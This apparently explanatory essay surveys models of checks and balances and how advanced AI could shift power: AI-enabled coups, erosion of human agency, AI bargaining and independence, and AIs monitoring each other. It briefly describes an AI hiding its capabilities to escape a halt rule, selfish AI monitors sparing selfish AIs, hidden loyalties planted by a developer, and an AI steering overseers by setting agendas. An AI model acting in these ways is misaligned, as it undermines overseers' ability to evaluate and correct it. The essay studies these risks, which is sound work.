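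Suppose half of politicians are competent, and half the time voters discover a reform's true quality before the next election. An incompetent veto player then passes about 40% of reforms. The table shows what happens to 100 proposals.

| | Good reforms carried out | Bad reforms carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 50 | 50 |
| One veto player | 35 | 10 |

The veto is worth having if a good reform helps people less than 2.7 times as much as a bad one hurts them. Gratton and Morelli find that vetoes are more valuable where voters have trouble judging a policy's effects. Many decisions about advanced AI would be hard to judge because their effects might take years to appear.

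A veto player who eventually agrees can still do harm by causing delay. If an epidemic doubles every three days, two weeks of negotiation let it grow 25-fold. But Gratton and Morelli cite Timothy Besley's comparison of countries, in which limits on the executive seemed to matter more than elections for how well they had prepared for a pandemic. Vetoes may therefore improve preparation for an emergency but slow the response to one. People who want a veto over AI systems that act within seconds would have to decide beforehand what those systems may do without approval.

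Adding vetoes doesn't always make policy change less likely, because voters can adjust. Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010), in *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, find that voters reward and punish politicians less bluntly when a president also needs the consent of Congress, so requiring that consent need not reduce the chance of a policy change.

### Why voters remove checks

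In 1999, 72% of voters in a Venezuelan referendum approved a constitution that abolished one of the two legislative chambers and gave President Hugo Chávez more power. Voters approved stronger presidencies in Ecuador in 2008, with 64% in favor, and in Bolivia in 2009, with 61%. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) argues that such votes can be rational, because checks that stop presidents from enriching themselves also make presidents cheaper to bribe.

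Suppose a president from the poor majority can raise 100 in taxes for the poor but also likes money. If the value the president puts on money rises with its square root, the model can produce these results.

| | President gets | Poor get | Rich gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Checks, no bribe | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Checks and a bribe | 20 | 60 | 20 |

Without checks, the president has already taken 20 and doesn't want more at the poor's expense, so the rich would have to pay at least as much as a policy change was worth to them. With checks, the president has nothing, so a bribe of 20 is enough to divert 40 from the poor to the rich. If $q$ is the probability that the rich manage to organise a bribe, the poor expect $100 - 40q$ with checks and 80 without them, so they should vote to remove the checks if $q$ is above one half.

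Forteza and Pereyra (2017), in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, object that this doesn't explain why the public supported stronger presidents with pro-market programmes in the 1990s. Rich elites mostly favoured those programmes, so they had no reason to bribe anyone to stop them. In the paper's model, voters remove checks because they think a legislature is blocking a reform the country needs.

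If voters lose 1 from the wrong policy and 0.4 from what an unchecked president takes, they should give the president special powers when they are more than 70% sure that the reform is necessary. A president who shares their interests proposes the reform only when it is necessary, so the proposal is good evidence. A president who would always propose it gives them no information by doing so, but they may still agree if they were already more than 70% sure.

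An AI in office might have no use for bribes, which would remove one reason for voters to abolish checks on it, although the rich could still try to influence its developer. Deadlock would still give voters a reason to abolish those checks. If an AI could quickly carry out popular reforms, voters might agree to give it power, and they would then have to judge whether its warnings about the harm delay would cause were honest.

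### Power that depends on obedience

Voters who have given up formal checks can still strike, withhold taxes or disobey orders. To cancel an election, a leader needs officials to close polling stations, soldiers to face the crowds, and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, the leader has to back down, even if the constitution allows the cancellation.

Suppose breaking up a protest takes 60 of an army's 100 units, and only 40% of the units staffed by people would obey the order. The order fails. If machines that always obey replace 33 of the units, about 27 of the remaining 67 would also obey, which brings the total to about 60, and the order succeeds. The same rate of refusal no longer gives the soldiers a collective veto, even though they still make up two-thirds of the army.

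*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use this kind of change to seize power. A head of state might replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person, or a developer might hide loyalties in systems that an army later buys. A group might also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking. AI systems that refused illegal orders could restore some of the protection that soldiers once gave, but only if the leader couldn't retrain or replace them.

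People could also lose their leverage without a coup. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) describes an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that governments, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thinking. Automation would end that reliance even if nobody intended to take power.

Taxes show how this might happen. If ordinary citizens pay 80% of a government's revenue, a tax strike by half of them cuts revenue by 40%. If companies run by AI pay 80% instead, the same strike cuts it by only 10%. The citizens have the same legal rights as before, but the companies' owners now have most of the leverage. Mohseni cites Michael Ross's research on oil-rich states as evidence that governments tend to be less accountable when they depend little on citizens' taxes.

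### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose ways to measure such a loss of influence. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. It describes decisions using decisive coalitions, which are groups that get their way whenever their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any single member would end this power.

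Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The table applies these measures to a committee that decides by majority vote.

| Committee | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | Number with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three people | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Three people and two AIs | 3 | 10 | 1 |
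| Two people and three AIs | 3 | 10 | 0 |

Removing two people from the five-person committee leaves power with fewer people, which Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement. Giving their seats to AIs is AI enfranchisement. The three remaining people can then outvote the AIs only if they all agree. If one more person is replaced, the AIs have a majority and can decide everything without the remaining people.

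AI can also gain influence without a vote, by controlling which options people consider. Suppose three people rank options A, B and C. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. In majority votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An AI that sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. To get A, it can schedule B against C, and then the winner, B, against A. To get B, it can start with A against C, and then schedule the winner, C, against B.

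At the extreme, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, which Moon and Boudreaux treat as the end state of lost agency. Who belongs to the coalition still matters, because it could be one AI, one human dictator, or, under a rule requiring everyone's consent, the whole group.

They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to track over time who can make decisions, and to keep the skills they would need to take decisions back from AI. Minimum levels would achieve little if the people involved approved almost everything, as property managers reportedly do with RealPage's recommended rents.

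### When an AI no longer needs people

A common hope is that people and AI will remain useful to each other, so that both will want a good relationship. Mohseni tests this hope, called mutualism after the biological term for a relationship that benefits two species, in a bargaining model. People receive a share $x$ of all resources, and the AI receives the rest. If people get at least a share $\bar{x}$, enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI uses, the AI produces

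$$\kappa(1 - x)$$

of whatever it wants, where κ is its capability. If people get less, it produces only a fraction θ of that amount. θ is therefore the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them at all.

AI also makes resources more productive in human hands. Suppose it makes them four times as productive, so that people need only 25% of resources to be as well off as they were before AI, when they had everything. Suppose also that $\bar{x}$ is 10%. An AI that doesn't care about people can produce $\kappa\theta$ by keeping all the resources, so it will give people at most a share of 1 − θ in return for their cooperation. A deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if θ is below 0.75.

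Capability cancels out of this condition because greater capability increases an AI's gains from working with people and from working alone by the same proportion. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI depends on people as well as how capable it is.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them only the 10% it needs them to have. By Mohseni's formula, this leaves human welfare at about half its level before AI. People would accept if refusing would leave them even worse off, for example because the AI would then outbid them for land and energy. This can happen even if the AI depends on people completely, just as employers can depend on workers they pay very little.

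People can also gain leverage over the AI by threatening to do damage. If it no longer needed them, they would have to be able to destroy more than 25% of its output to secure their 25% share. Mohseni expects this leverage to shrink too, unless the damage people could do grows as fast as the AI's output.

Without leverage, people have to rely on the AI caring about them. Let α be the weight it gives to human welfare, and 1 − α the weight it gives to its own output. When θ is 1 and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people stay above their earlier standard of living only if

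$$\alpha > \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + s/e},$$

where $s$ is the productivity of resources in human hands, 4 in this example, and $e$ is about 2.72. If κ is 10, α must be above 0.87. If κ rises to 100, α must be above 0.99, because every unit of resources that the AI leaves to people now costs it ten times as much output. The exact values depend on the units chosen for output and welfare, but the required weight approaches 1 as κ grows.

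That result depends on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals. If $s$ also rose tenfold, people would need a much smaller share of resources, and the threshold would go back to 0.87. If the AI could satisfy its goals with limited resources, even less concern for people would be enough. It might also leave them alone, in which case they would lose nothing when bargaining failed. Mohseni accepts this objection, but thinks it unlikely to apply to an AI that always has a use for more land, energy and materials.

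Mohseni assumes, without proving, that AI will become more independent and gain bargaining power as it becomes more capable. New kinds of work for people could keep AI dependent on them. But past usefulness gives no lasting protection. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

People might try to keep their leverage by stopping AI development before the AI becomes independent. They would do so if they expected a worse deal afterwards, even when they and the AI could both gain from continuing. A credible promise of good terms would solve this problem, and Mohseni advises securing one while people can still stop development.

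A rule to halt any AI that becomes too capable could lead even an AI that cared about people to hide its abilities. Tests would then understate how capable it was, and finding that it had hidden something wouldn't show that it was hostile.

### Using several AIs as checks

If several AIs compete to work with people, people can demand better terms. In Mohseni's model, competition can raise the human share to as much as 1 − θ, where θ is the AIs' degree of independence from people. If the AIs are 50% independent, people could get half of all resources instead of 10%. If they are 85% independent, people could get at most 15%, which is less than the 25% they need. Competition lets people receive the full value of their help, but that value falls to zero when AIs can do everything without them.

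Competition among people weakens their leverage. If an AI can buy the same service from any of several groups, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have if bargaining failed. A union of all the suppliers could prevent this. Control of something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as computer chips, could also prevent it, but the benefits would go to whoever controlled the chips. Average human welfare could then stay above its earlier level while most people's welfare fell below it.

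AIs might also police each other. Suppose AIs that keep more resources make more copies of themselves. AIs that care about people leave 25% of their resources to people, while selfish AIs leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and confiscate everything they have, a selfish AI loses 50% on average. This is more than the 25% it saves by leaving people nothing, so selfish AIs die out.

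If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, however, selfish monitors let selfish AIs go. Selfish AIs then die out if they start below a tipping point of 50% of the population and take over if they start above it. If honest monitors caught only 30% of offenders, the tipping point would fall to about 17%. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

AIs with different interests may check each other without protecting people. Suppose two AIs must both approve any change in how an economy divides its income. If a change would take 100 from people and give it all to one AI, the other AI has a reason to veto it. If the two AIs would get 50 each, both approve unless people can make each of them lose more than 50 by doing so. The AIs might also veto a change that took 100 from them and gave it to people.

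The AIs' judgements also need to differ. Having competing owners doesn't guarantee this, because models from different companies share many errors. People therefore need some control of their own, such as the ability to cut off an AI's computing power, and enough understanding to know when to use it.

### The case against many powerful AIs

Giving more people powerful AI also gives more people the chance to misuse it. Suppose each holder has an independent 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, for example by releasing an engineered virus. With ten holders, the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%, and with a hundred it is 63%. Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some future technology might let small groups do so much damage that only very effective policing and global governance could prevent disaster.

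These figures don't include the effect of defence. If other people's AIs could stop nine out of ten attacks, the yearly risk with a hundred holders would fall to about 9.5%. The single holder might also use its power to dominate everybody else. If domination would be as bad as the catastrophe, one holder is safer than ten undefended ones only when the yearly chance of domination is below about 8.6%. So the argument depends partly on whether defence can keep up with attack, which may differ between computer viruses and biological ones.

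Several developers may also race each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, the risk of disaster can increase when there are more teams or when teams know how capable their rivals are. States might similarly give their AIs control of weapons because they fear that rivals will respond faster.

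Concentrated power can cause conflict too, because rivals may fight to control it. *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* (Li, Roland and Xie, 2023) finds that in a divided society, only giving individuals a veto against their own persecution can remove the risk of violent contests for power. In a more cohesive society, a court that reviews persecution can also remove this risk, but only if its judges can't later join the executive. Such protections would also make a single powerful AI less dangerous to the groups that don't control it, because they would have less to lose from losing a power struggle.

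Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people need to keep meaningful agency, and that competing powers need to keep enough stability between them to make that possible. They think neither goal can be achieved without the other.

One possible compromise is to limit how many groups can run the most dangerous systems, but require several bodies to consent before those systems take major actions. This spreads the power to block an action without spreading the power to carry it out. It would suit decisions such as deploying an AI-controlled army, where wrongly approving the action is much worse than delaying it. It would suit emergencies less well, and it wouldn't stop anyone outside the agreement from building a similar system.

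The bodies that give consent would also need their own experts and sources of information. If they learned about each proposal only from the AI that made it, that AI could steer their decisions, just as the three voters' AI could by setting the order of the votes.
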